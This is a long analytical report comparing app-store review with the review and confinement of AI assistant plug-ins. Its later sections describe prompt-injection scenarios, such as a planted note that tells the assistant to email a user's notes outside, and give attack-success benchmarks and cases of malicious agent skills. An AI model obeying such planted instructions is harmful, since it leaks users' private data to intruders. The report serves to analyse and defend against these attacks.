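Apple's Guideline 2.5.2 restricts how an app's features can change after review. The app must be self-contained, and it may not download or run code that "introduces or changes features or functionality". Apple makes a narrow exception for apps that teach programming, provided users can see and edit all the downloaded code. Acme's phone app can therefore download any number of notes and pictures, but not new program code. If Acme follows the rule, a reviewer who has examined the app knows roughly what it can do with anything it downloads later.

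The rule depends on telling code from content, and that distinction is less clear with language models. A phone app only displays the text of a note, but a model may act on it, so Acme can change what the assistant does by changing what search_notes returns. OpenAI couldn't ban plug-ins from sending text that influences the model, because the purpose of that text is to influence the answer. Anthropic bans tool descriptions that send Claude to an outside source for instructions, which is close to 2.5.2, but this ban concerns descriptions, and most of the text a model receives from a plug-in comes in the results.

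Apple's rule for the Mac App Store may be easier to adapt. Mac apps may not download code or resources that "significantly change the app from what we see during the review process". A store could apply that test to a plug-in without deciding whether text counts as code, but someone would still have to notice the change.

Guideline 4.7 covers software that an app offers but does not contain in its package, and explicitly includes chatbots, plug-ins, mini apps and streamed games. Apple holds the host app's developer responsible for all of this software and may reject the host if any of it breaks the guidelines. The host must be able to filter objectionable material, handle complaints and block abusive users, and it must provide an index with a link to every item. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that Apple's November 2025 revision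 kept the requirement that embedded software such as mini apps follow App Store rules.

ChatGPT has an iPhone app, so on a plain reading of guideline 4.7, OpenAI is responsible to Apple for Acme Notes. That is sensible, since OpenAI, unlike Apple, sees the tool definitions. The penalty is less suitable, because Apple is unlikely to remove ChatGPT over one bad notes plug-in and so has little leverage until a problem becomes large.

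### Apps that write software

"Vibe coding", or making software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language, made Guideline 2.5.2 harder to apply in 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), citing The Information, reported in March that Apple had blocked updates to two such apps, Replit and Vibecode, until their developers made changes. Apple objected that some features broke its long-standing ban on running code that alters an app or other apps. A reviewer testing Replit can't know what programs users will later ask it to write.

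An Apple spokesperson said the policy was not aimed specifically at vibe coding. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe coding apps from publishing updates* interpreted it as a move against potential competition. heise online's *Apple blocks updates for vibe-coding apps* interpreted it as aimed only at web apps that bypass the App Store, not at vibe coding itself. These explanations are compatible, because a generated program that runs inside another app bypasses both Apple's review and its store.

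*Apple blocks vibe-coding apps from App Store, freezing a $100M-valued startup's updates* (2026), a news summary by TBPN Digest, adds that Apple removed a third vibe-coding app. Its developer had tried to comply by running the generated code in a web view, a browser window inside the app, but Apple rejected that approach. If that account is right, developers will struggle to tell what Apple allows, because guideline 4.7 lets an app offer web-based mini apps that are not included in its package.

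In *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, the Mac developer Michael Tsai asked why, if the apps had been breaking a long-standing rule, Apple blocked their updates instead of rejecting the apps long before. Part of the answer may be that Apple mainly checks an app when its developer submits a new version. An app that was wrongly approved can stay in the store unchanged until its next update, so a developer who updates often gets caught sooner.

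An AI store can't copy Apple's guideline 2.5.2 literally. Agents such as Codex routinely write and run new code, and banning that would rule out most of what people use them for.

### "Jekyll and Hyde" apps

Some developers change an app to deceive the reviewer. In Epic v. Apple, programs that behave well during review and badly afterwards were called "Jekyll and Hyde" apps. The court found that Apple's ability to stop them had been limited, though it noted that Apple had later introduced dynamic analysis. This method, which runs an app under observation, helps if the bad behavior appears during the test but does little against an app that waits for a signal from its developer's server.

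A network of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake sexual images, used such a signal. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED magazine investigation into more than 400 connected apps and web domains, many of which posed as everyday services such as language tuition. After each download, the app sent a server details such as the user's language and where the user had come from, and the server's reply determined whether the app showed its explicit version. Paul Bouchaud, of the research organisation AI Forensics, reverse-engineered the code and found no clear list of triggers, but one appeared to be arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms.

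The Taiwanese news article *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026) gives a total of 444 app records, though not all of the apps were in the stores at the same time. On 11 September 2026, the researchers still found 27 of the apps on Google Play and 21 in Apple's App Store. Apple told WIRED that the apps had followed the rules at review and that the developers had replaced the web content after approval.

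Apple's explanation and Bouchaud's require different remedies. If the developers replaced the content for everyone after approval, Apple could catch them by reopening each app a week later. But if the server chose a version for each user, a reviewer who reached the app through the store's own pages would see a harmless photo editor every week. To see what customers saw, the reviewer would have to click on the advertisement first. The developers may have used both tricks, since a server that can choose a version for each user can also show the harmless one to everyone until the review is over.

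Tsai concludes that app review can't defend against bait-and-switch and can only police it afterwards. That is largely true of content on a server, but having the app's package still helps. Bouchaud could take an app apart and find the call to the server, and Apple has the same packages. The call alone is weak evidence, though, because honest apps also use a server to decide what to show, for example when a developer tests a new design on a few users. With a remote plug-in, the store doesn't get even this evidence, because the developer's server makes the choice where the store can't see it.

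A few weeks before WIRED published, Apple had responded to such tactics with another rule, Guideline 2.5.19, dated 16 October 2026. It targets apps that behave one way during review and another after approval. Apple presented the rule as a restatement of an existing ban, according to Rijo (2026) in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*. Developers who break it risk having their apps removed and being expelled from Apple's developer programme, according to Rechsteiner (2026) in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*. This may deter a developer with an established business, but the nudify network had at times published dozens of apps a week, so it could presumably absorb the loss of some.

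An approved app can also become a problem even if its developer hid nothing from reviewers. In January 2026 three US senators urged Apple and Google to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, after people had used it to make sexualised images of real people. Outlook Business' *Apple, Google Under Fire for Hosting AI Apps* connects the controversy with growing scrutiny of AI image tools. Grok's image generator runs on xAI's servers, so xAI can tighten or loosen its limits without submitting a new version to either store. A reviewer who sees Grok refuse a request can't assume that it will still refuse a month later.

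### OpenAI's continuous review

At first, OpenAI handled changes after approval much as phone app stores do. A reply in the thread *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission* on OpenAI's developer forum explained that a published version was locked, and that even small changes to the tools or display needed a new draft and another review. This was awkward because the locked version still used the developer's live server. One team wanted to adopt the connection method now recommended for MCP, but feared that updating its server would break the published version. Another participant suggested supporting both methods for a while.

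OpenAI now uses what it calls continuous review. After a plug-in is first published, OpenAI scans the plug-in's server every day and compares the tools with the definitions it last approved. Developers can also request a scan right after making a change. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If the developer changes a tool, the old definition remains in use until the new one passes. OpenAI removes a deleted tool as soon as a scan shows that it is gone. Each tool passes or fails separately, and an unfinished check doesn't count as a pass even if it has found nothing wrong.

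OpenAI's documentation gives an example that could be the next version of a plug-in like Acme Notes. The developer adds a tool called `create_note`, changes `search` to accept a folder name, and deletes `archive_note`. In the next scan, `create_note` passes and OpenAI holds the change to `search`.

| Change on the server | Before the scan | After the scan |
|---|---|---|
| create_note added | The model can't use it | The model can use it |
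| search accepts a folder | Old definition, new code | Old definition, new code |
| archive_note deleted | The model may still call it, and the call may fail | OpenAI has removed it |

The model is still using the live definition of search, which doesn't include a folder, while the server is running new code that accepts one. Users can still search because the folder is optional. If the developer had made it compulsory, every search would fail, since the model wouldn't send one. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep the server compatible with the live definitions and, if a change breaks something, to reverse it instead of waiting for review.

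Continuous review stops a dishonest developer from getting a harmless definition approved and adding "always use this tool first" the next day, because the model keeps receiving the approved text until software has checked the new version. It also helps honest developers, who no longer need a full review to reword a description. They therefore have less reason to hide changes in the back end, as Alexa developers did to avoid certification.

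The drawback is that software alone can approve a large change, while a new icon requires a new package and another review. Acme Notes passed review as a plug-in that searches and reads notes. If Acme later adds a tool called delete_notes and it passes the automated checks, ChatGPT can start using it, even though "Delete all my notes" was one of the requests the plug-in was supposed to decline. OpenAI doesn't mention running the eight trial requests again in its procedure.

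OpenAI could fix this with fairly little extra work by sending a plug-in back for full review when it gains its first tool that can alter or delete data. Each tool already has a label indicating whether it can do so, and the daily scan compares these labels.

### What the scan leaves out

OpenAI keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", so developers can change the server's code without a scan or a new submission, as long as it still fits the published definitions. The change takes effect immediately.

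Suppose Acme's new owner makes two changes to search_notes. The server now sends a copy of every search to an advertising company, and it adds to each result an instruction for the assistant to recommend Acme's paid plan. The tool keeps the same name and description, takes the same input and still returns text, so the daily scan compares the definitions and finds no difference. ChatGPT receives the added instruction and might ignore it, but nobody outside the two companies can see the copying.

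Some plug-ins also display their own interface inside ChatGPT, and their developers can replace its content at the same address without a new review if the new content remains compatible. Users may see the change at once, or up to an hour later if ChatGPT still has a stored copy. The nudify apps abused much the same freedom with their web pages. As a safeguard, OpenAI checks the list of web domains from which the interface may load material, so a developer can't add a domain without review. But the developer can still put new material on a domain that is already on the list.

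The table sets out what can change in a published plug-in such as Acme Notes.

| What changes | Who can see the change | What triggers a check |
|---|---|---|
| Package: listing, icons, skills | Acme and OpenAI | A new ZIP, which goes through review |
| Tool definitions | Acme and OpenAI | The daily scan, or one that Acme requests |
| Server code | Acme | Nothing routine; user reports may lead to an investigation |
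| Returned data | Acme, and ChatGPT and the user in each conversation | Nothing routine; user reports may lead to an investigation |
| A model that Acme uses on its server | Acme and its model supplier | Nothing routine; user reports may lead to an investigation |
| The assistant's model | OpenAI | No plug-in review in the published procedure |

Acme might itself use a language model, for instance to shorten long notes before returning them. If it switches to a cheaper model, the summaries may start to include deadlines that nobody set, even though the tool definition hasn't changed. Acme may also have to switch models if its supplier withdraws the old one.

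When OpenAI replaces the assistant's model, every plug-in may behave differently on the same day, even though no developer has changed anything. The new model might write better search terms for Acme Notes, but it might also choose the wrong tool more often or follow a planted instruction that the old one ignored. iPhone developers face something similar when Apple updates the operating system. Apple requires apps to run on the current version and gives developers test versions months in advance. An incompatible app will often crash or look wrong, but a plug-in may keep giving plausible answers that are slightly worse, and weeks could pass before anyone notices.

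### Hosting or signing the server's code

OpenAI could run the plug-ins' code on its own computers. It would have a copy of every version, could compare each one with the last and could hold an update until it passed review. This would give OpenAI much of what Apple and Google get from receiving each app as a package. As the Alexa experiment showed, it would work only if OpenAI examined the code.

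Hosting would be expensive, because OpenAI would have to pay for the computers or charge developers for them. An urgent security repair might also have to wait in the same queue as a new feature. Hosting would help least with the biggest services. Expedia couldn't move its whole booking system to OpenAI, so OpenAI would host only a thin layer that passed requests on to Expedia's own servers, which could still change. Hosting makes more sense for a small plug-in, such as a unit converter, that needs no outside service. OpenAI could cut it off from the internet altogether.

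Acme could instead keep its server and sign each version of the code, as phone developers sign their packages. But a signature doesn't prove that Acme's server is running the signed version. A dishonest developer could report the approved version number to OpenAI and run different code.

Remote attestation, which some processors support, is a way round this. The processor measures the program it has loaded and signs the result, which ChatGPT could check before sending any data. Developers would have to rent suitable machines and submit every new version, and somebody would still have to review the code. Attestation also doesn't cover what is in the database or what happens to data once the program has passed it to another service. Requiring attestation is too much to ask of a recipe plug-in, but it may be reasonable for one that handles medical records.

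### Notice and repeat testing

Advance notice of model changes would take much less work. OpenAI could let developers try a new model a few weeks before users get it, and run each plug-in's trial requests on both models. OpenAI already has the requests and the test accounts. A plug-in that passed with the old model and failed with the new one would need attention. But OpenAI would have to delay the new model or run both for a while, and small developers would have to test their plug-ins every time the model changed.

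OpenAI could also require developers to report changes to the models on their own servers. It couldn't verify these reports, so they would mainly help explain a fault that someone had already noticed.

Requiring notice of changes won't catch a developer who changes the server in secret. For that, a store has to retest plug-ins after publication, without warning. If it tests each plug-in once a week, a harmful change that affects every user and could come at any time would last three and a half days on average before the next test.

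A change that affects only some users is harder to find. If the server misbehaves towards one user in a hundred, the store again needs 299 tests for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and each test has to come from a separate account that looks like any other customer's. Even that may not be enough. The nudify apps hid their explicit version from reviewers without recognising them individually, apparently by showing it only to people who arrived in a particular way.

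The test account that Acme sets up for OpenAI's reviewers won't work for this purpose. OpenAI would have to open ordinary Acme accounts, pay for them if Acme charges, fill them with believable notes, and connect the way real users do. For a plug-in that gives access to a bank or a hospital, OpenAI may have no honest way to open such accounts.

The number of tests is also a problem. Suppose a directory has 10,000 plug-ins and the store runs 300 conversations with each of them every week. If a judge model wrongly flags 2 per cent of good conversations, reviewers will have to read about 60,000 false alarms a week. At a minute each, that would take 1,000 hours, the weekly work of roughly 25 full-time reviewers. The store could reduce the work by testing plug-ins with many users or risky tools every week and the rest at random a few times a year.

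OpenAI could also look for changes in what servers send to real users. If search_notes had returned only notes for six months and then began to include instructions to the assistant, software could flag the change for a new review. A developer couldn't evade this check by sending testers different responses, because the check uses real conversations. But OpenAI would have to analyse people's private notes, or at least the pattern of what the server returns, and it still wouldn't see what Acme does with the data on its own machines.

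### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers want to improve their models without applying for permission every time. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, the manufacturer uses the plan to describe the intended changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

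A plan for Acme Notes might allow Acme to improve how it ranks search results if it first ran 500 standard searches and found the right note at least as often as before. The plan could also allow new filters, such as the folder filter in OpenAI's example. Acme would need a new review before sharing users' data with another company or adding a tool that could delete notes.

OpenAI's present system already resembles a very simple plan shared by all developers, under which they can change their servers freely as long as the published definitions still work. This keeps the model and server compatible, but sets no standard for how well the server does its job or what it does with the data. An individual plan could set standards for both.

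Such a plan would take time to write and expertise to judge. That effort is worthwhile for a device that reads heart scans, but hardly for a plug-in that suggests recipes. The FDA can also inspect a manufacturer's records and take it to court. But if Acme said it had run the 500 searches, OpenAI would have to believe Acme or repeat the searches. Plans would therefore be most useful for plug-ins that deal with health, money or company records, and only if the store also ran some of the tests itself.

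## Limiting what an approved plug-in can do

Approving an occasional bad product does little harm if the product can't do much once installed. On a phone, the operating system provides most of this protection. For a plug-in, protection depends on the assistant, the developer's server and the user, and one of the limits is only a label that the developer fills in.

### How a phone confines an app

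Suppose Acme's phone app passes review and then starts spying on its users. The sandbox still keeps the app out of other apps' files, and the app can't get a user's photos or location without a permission that the user can later withdraw in settings. On an iPhone, some functions, such as reading health records, also require an entitlement, a right written into the signed package. Acme can't add one after review without breaking the package's signature. The phone enforces these limits while the app runs, regardless of what Acme wrote in its listing.

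These protections have gaps. The sandbox was only one of the four layers that the court counted in Epic v. Apple, and people often grant permissions by mistake. The phone also controls what data an app can obtain more tightly than how the app uses it. A dishonest Acme couldn't read a user's e-mail, but it could upload every note the user typed into its app.

### Scopes, panels and approval

When a user connects Acme Notes, Acme's sign-in page lists the scopes, or kinds of access, that ChatGPT is requesting, such as reading the notes in one workspace. If the user agrees, Acme gives ChatGPT a token to send with each request. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the model never receives the token, which makes it harder to extract with planted text. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells developers to check the scopes on every call. If Acme does so, a read-only token can't be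 used to delete a note, even if somebody has tricked the model into trying.

Scopes work much like phone permissions, except that Acme enforces them. They protect the user's notes from a confused or manipulated assistant, but not from Acme, which already has the notes.

If a plug-in displays its own interface in the chat, ChatGPT runs that panel in an isolated frame. The panel can't use the clipboard, and it can contact only the web domains on a list that OpenAI checks, called a content security policy. But if the developer embeds one of its own web pages in the panel, that page follows its own policy. OpenAI also puts no network limits on the developer's server, which can send data anywhere.

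ChatGPT can also ask the user before it uses a tool. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Users can't choose the last setting for all their apps at once, but it may be available for a single app. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending an e-mail, deleting a file and making a purchase. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without asking. The June 2026 whitepaper still described confirmation as a requirement for changes to outside services. That same month, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users gained the option to have ChatGPT ask only before important changes.

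OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that these settings only determine when ChatGPT asks before using access a plug-in already has. None of them reduces what the plug-in can reach.

A request that only fetches data can still do harm, because a search sends the search terms to the plug-in's developer. In mid-2025, Microsoft's Copilot by default showed users the data it was about to send to a plug-in and asked them to approve sending it. It normally offered an "always allow" option only for requests that fetched data.

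### What the tool labels mean

An assistant needs a description of what each tool does to decide when to ask. MCP has standard labels for this, and OpenAI requires three of them. The table applies OpenAI's rules to Acme's two tools, to a delete_notes tool that Acme might add, and to a send_email tool from another developer's plug-in.

| Label | True if the tool | search_notes and read_note | delete_notes | send_email |
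|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | only retrieves or calculates, and changes nothing | true | false | false |
| destructiveHint | may delete, overwrite or do something irreversible | false | true | true |
| openWorldHint | deals with the public internet or an open-ended set of people or services | false | false | true |

delete_notes would still count as destructive if Acme added a recycle bin, because OpenAI doesn't accept an undo function as sufficient reason to set that label to false. The last label should be false because Acme's tools reach only a private workspace, even though its server is on the internet. A shared note can still contain a planted instruction, which an assistant would miss if it took "false" to mean that the text is safe.

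If a developer leaves a label out, MCP's default is to treat the tool as one that can change things, may be destructive and reaches the outside world. OpenAI doesn't let developers leave labels out, and they can appeal if its automatic check finds a label that doesn't match the tool.

Once the plug-in is live, however, a label is only the developer's claim. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original discussion how an assistant could use information it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification calls every label a hint and lets each assistant decide how much weight to give it. OpenAI tells developers that labels "do not grant permission".

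If Acme dishonestly labelled delete_notes as read-only and OpenAI missed it, a user who had allowed reading without confirmation might lose notes without warning. By contrast, a phone app without camera permission can't take a picture, whatever its developer has claimed.

| Phone protection | Nearest counterpart for Acme Notes | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to use photos or location | Scopes on the user's Acme account | Acme's server | Acme's own use of the notes |
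| Sandbox around the app | Content security policy around the panel | The user's browser or ChatGPT app | Acme's server and any embedded pages |
| Permission request from the operating system | Approval request from ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Actions the user has allowed in advance |
| Entitlement in the signed package | Tool labels | OpenAI checks them, but they block nothing by themselves | False labels that pass the check |

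### Why a model's context is not a sandbox

A model's context is the text it works from: the user's request, the definitions of the available tools, and the results those tools have returned. All of this reaches the model as one sequence, and no operating system separates Acme's text from another developer's. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also read general instructions from plug-ins' servers. These instructions can describe how several tools work together.

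Even harmless instructions from one plug-in can change how the model uses another. Suppose Acme's instructions tell the model to write dates with the month first. The model might then send 3 April to a British restaurant plug-in as 4/3, and the plug-in would book a table for 4 March. OpenAI bans text that steers the model between plug-ins, but this is only a rule for developers, and nothing in the model confines Acme's instructions to Acme's tools.

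Information can also leak to the plug-in. A plug-in doesn't get free access to the conversation, but the model writes each request to it and may include relevant details from the chat or from ChatGPT's memory of the user. If the model has just read an e-mail about the launch, a phrase from that e-mail could end up in a search sent to Acme.

Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation. Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over text in documents. This helps, but a cleverly written document can sometimes overcome the training.

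### How often prompt injection works

Gray Swan, a security company, runs a recurring public competition in which people plant text for AI agents to read, trying to make them leak data, destroy files or move money. The company built the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,679 attacks made from successful entries, covering 41 kinds of harmful behavior in tool use, coding and operating a computer.

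The most detailed results here are for Anthropic's Claude models. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat (for Opus 4.6), and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (for the last three rows).

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
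| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

Only the two Gray Swan results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 compare models directly, and they show a clear improvement. Results also depend heavily on the setting, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one but usually failed against a persistent attacker in another.

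Repeated attempts help attackers, but less than a simple calculation would suggest. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 63 per cent. Some situations evidently withstood many attacks while others failed quickly, so an average is a poor guide to the risk of a particular combination of plug-ins.

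No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which is an excellent result. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent by the formula used earlier for test cases, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. The competition's organisers also give AI developers the attacks that people used on their models. This helps the developers build defences, but later scores on similar attacks may then overstate how well the models resist new ones.

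OpenAI's results also depend on how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, as a planted note would. Anthropic calls its later Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the outside benchmark. Models are getting better at resisting these attacks, but an attacker can share the same note with thousands of users and needs only a few successes.

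### Acme Notes beside an e-mail tool

In the first case, Acme Notes is the only plug-in in use, and it has permission to read one workspace. An intruder has shared a note there containing instructions for the assistant to send the user's other notes to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the launch notes, search_notes returns the planted note along with the others, and the model tries to follow its instructions.

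The model can search for more notes, but Acme Notes has no tool for sending them anywhere. The user may get a false or strange summary, but the notes won't be sent elsewhere unless one of ChatGPT's built-in functions can send them. Web browsing could, since a request for a page can carry data in its address, and OpenAI has separate protections against that.

Now the user installs an e-mail plug-in that can send messages. Acme Notes and the planted note haven't changed, but the model can now collect the notes with one plug-in and mail them with the other. Both plug-ins may have honest developers and correct labels, and both may have passed review without problems. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a means of communicating with outsiders. Acme Notes already provided the first two. If the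 e-mail plug-in can also read incoming mail, the intruder can send the planted text by e-mail instead of getting into the workspace.

On an iPhone, Acme's app could prepare a message from the user's mail account, but the user would have to press Send. ChatGPT's approval request can also let the user decide whether a message is sent, unless the user has turned the request off for that tool.

Reviewers can't test every combination of plug-ins, because a directory of 10,000 contains almost 50 million possible pairs alone. OpenAI could test Acme Notes with the most popular e-mail plug-ins, but the limits also need to depend on what each user has connected, information the assistant has but the reviewer lacks.

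### Skills that run on the user's computer

A remote tool receives what the model sends it. Acme's server can misuse that information, but it can't open files on the user's laptop. A skill can include scripts, and if an agent runs one on the user's computer without a sandbox, the script can read or delete anything the user can, including files that contain passwords.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) analysed skills from two public marketplaces. Of the skills confirmed as malicious, 91 per cent combined harmful code with prompt injection. The injected text gets the agent to accept code that a person would normally reject, and the code then does things that text alone can't. The researchers work for Snyk, which makes security scanners, but they confirmed these cases by hand.

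They also flagged 9 of the 100 most-used skills in one marketplace because they brought in outside content. Such a skill may be harmless as written, but anyone who can edit that content may be able to influence the agent. Another skill, for the website Moltbook, had agents check the site regularly and replace their instructions with any newer version, so the site's operator could have given new instructions to every agent using the skill.

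The phone's approach carries over best here, because the code runs on a computer that the user or the AI company controls. Codex has a sandbox, and companies can set its rules centrally. Users who give Codex internet access can restrict it to particular domains. Each domain they allow may let another skill work, but it also gives a bad script another place to send data.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

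Some limits work even when the model follows injected instructions. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise can restrict the values a tool will accept, for instance by letting send_email send only to addresses at their own company. In the worked example, this would block email to the intruder's outside address. It would also prevent anyone from using the tool to write to customers, and an intruder with a company address could still receive the notes.

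Administrators can also keep new actions switched off until they have looked at them. This helps when a new tool, such as delete_notes, becomes available after only automatic checks. Personal users don't have an administrator to do this.

Lockdown Mode is much broader. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). It is designed on the assumption that some injections will succeed, and it tries to block the routes by which they could send data out. In this mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages and cannot use deep research or agent mode, which carries out tasks on the web. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live connections and write actions that conflict with its protections, which could include those of Acme Notes.

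The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concludes that the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* recommends the mode for people with sensitive data but acknowledges that data could still escape, for example through apps that remain on. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. OpenAI hasn't said how many attacks the mode stops, so users can judge the loss of features more easily than the added protection.

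A more selective system would track what the model had read. Both tools would work normally until search_notes returned a shared note, after which the assistant would block send_email or ask for approval. MCP's present labels aren't detailed enough for this, and GitHub and OpenAI have drafted additional ones for trust and sensitivity. But people install a notes plug-in and an e-mail plug-in together to e-mail their notes, so they would be blocked or asked for approval during much of their ordinary work. The store or the assistant would also have to assign the labels, because a dishonest developer could avoid the restriction by assigning false ones.

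Meta uses separate software to look for injected text and to check whether an agent is still doing what the user asked. VentureBeat reports that this cut the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, from 17.6 to 1.75 per cent. That is a useful reduction, but the figures don't show how many legitimate tasks the software interrupted. These checks also rely on models, which can miss an attack, whereas a list of permitted addresses works the same way every time. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls for careful implementation and clearer specifications to make MCP secure by default.

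### Approving without reading

Confirmation is a weak protection if people click Allow without reading. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that ChatGPT asks for approval every time it updates a project record. The user always approves and would like an option to turn the requests off. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but someone who has approved many harmless requests could start approving new ones without reading them. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes.

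OpenAI's low-risk setting should help by reducing permission requests and reserving them for more important actions. It works only if ChatGPT classifies actions correctly, since it would never ask about a dangerous action it had classed as low-risk. The remaining requests also need to show details such as the recipient and the full message, rather than just "Allow this action?", so that users have something to check and may notice a stranger's address.

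OpenAI is stricter about plug-ins that trade shares or other assets. The user has to confirm each trade on the financial company's screen, and a saved permission in ChatGPT is not enough. Confirming every routine change to project records this way would be too burdensome, but sending private notes outside the user's company happens less often and may justify a similar check.

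## What gets through, and how it is found and removed

Some harmful products will pass review and then get round the limits on what they can do. The store has to find and remove them, and make it hard for their developers to come back. Apple and Google report large totals for this work but publish little about what they miss. Outsiders know more about AI skills, because they can collect and scan most of an open marketplace's catalogue.

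### How often app review is wrong

In Epic v. Apple, a former head of Apple's app review testified that the review's error rate was about 15 per cent in 2015. Craig Federighi confirmed that the rate was generally small. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this but also found that some malware got through review.

The judgment doesn't define an error, so the 15 per cent could cover wrong approvals, wrong rejections or both. The figure is also more than ten years old, and Apple has changed its tools since. At the volume of submissions Apple handled in 2025, the same rate would mean over 1.3 million wrong decisions a year. The harm depends on the kind of mistake. Wrongly rejecting a recipe app delays its developer by a few days, whereas users can lose their savings if reviewers approve a copy of a banking app.

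Both sides at the trial also cited Apple's overall rejection rate, which the judge warned does not measure errors. Suppose two stores each receive 100 submissions and reject 23. The first store received 23 bad apps and rejected them all. The second received 30 bad apps, rejected 13 of them along with 10 good apps, and put the other 17 bad apps on sale. The stores have the same rejection rate, even though the second made 27 mistakes and the first made none.

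Comparing stores is another way to estimate what review achieves. The Nokia report that the court relied on also attributed Android's higher malware rates to disguised apps in third-party stores. The court described Google Play as secure but found that various other Android stores let blacklisted apps operate. Comparing Android with the iPhone is less useful, because Android also had a weaker sandbox, and the judge didn't decide which was safer.

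Google's figures for 2025 are consistent with this, but they don't include a rate either. Play Protect, the scanner built into Android phones, identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play that year. Google gives no matching count for apps from its own store, and no total for either group.

Individual cases, such as the "nudify" apps still in both stores in September 2026, show only that some bad apps get through. Even Apple's best evidence on malware is about the Mac, where 110 instances got past its automatic scans in 2020, according to Federighi.

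### Removing an app

Rechecks after release and complaints in users' reviews can both reveal a bad app, but people manipulate reviews. Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in 2025, some meant to raise an app's rating and others to lower it.

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads, but people who already have the app may still be using it. On Android, Play Protect addresses this by scanning apps on the phone itself. Google says Play Protect scans over 350 billion apps a day, which must count the same apps many times on different phones. If it finds a malicious app, it warns the user or blocks the app.

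Play Protect may also automatically block the installation of an app that comes from a web browser or messaging app and requests a permission that fraudsters often abuse. In 2025 it blocked 266 million such attempts, involving 872,000 different apps. Scammers sometimes phone people and talk them into switching Play Protect off, so Google now prevents users from doing that during a call.

In 2025, Apple removed 166,899 apps from the App Store, which has about 2.2 million. It cited fraud for 90,608 and removed another 72,271 in a continuing clean-up of outdated apps. Other reasons were much rarer, with 1,177 removals for infringing intellectual property, 418 for spam and 360 for sexual content. Governments demanded the removal of 2,045 apps, more than half of them in Russia, and Apple removed these only in the country that made the demand.

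The total is therefore a poor measure of safety, since over two-fifths of the removals were housekeeping. Even the fraud figure can't be used as an error rate, because some of those apps may have followed the rules when Apple approved them, and Apple may have approved others years earlier. Apple also doesn't say how it found them, how many people had downloaded them or how long they had been available. That time matters because removing 90,000 fraudulent apps within an hour would protect users much better than removing them after a year.

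Apple also closed 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all for fraud. That is more than twice the number of apps it removed for fraud, so at least 100,000 of those accounts had no app removed for fraud that year. Apple presumably closed many of them before the developers had published anything.

### Counting malicious skills

Most of the evidence on AI skills comes from marketplaces that did little or no review at the time. The best known is ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and often has permission to run any command. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and within three months researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub.

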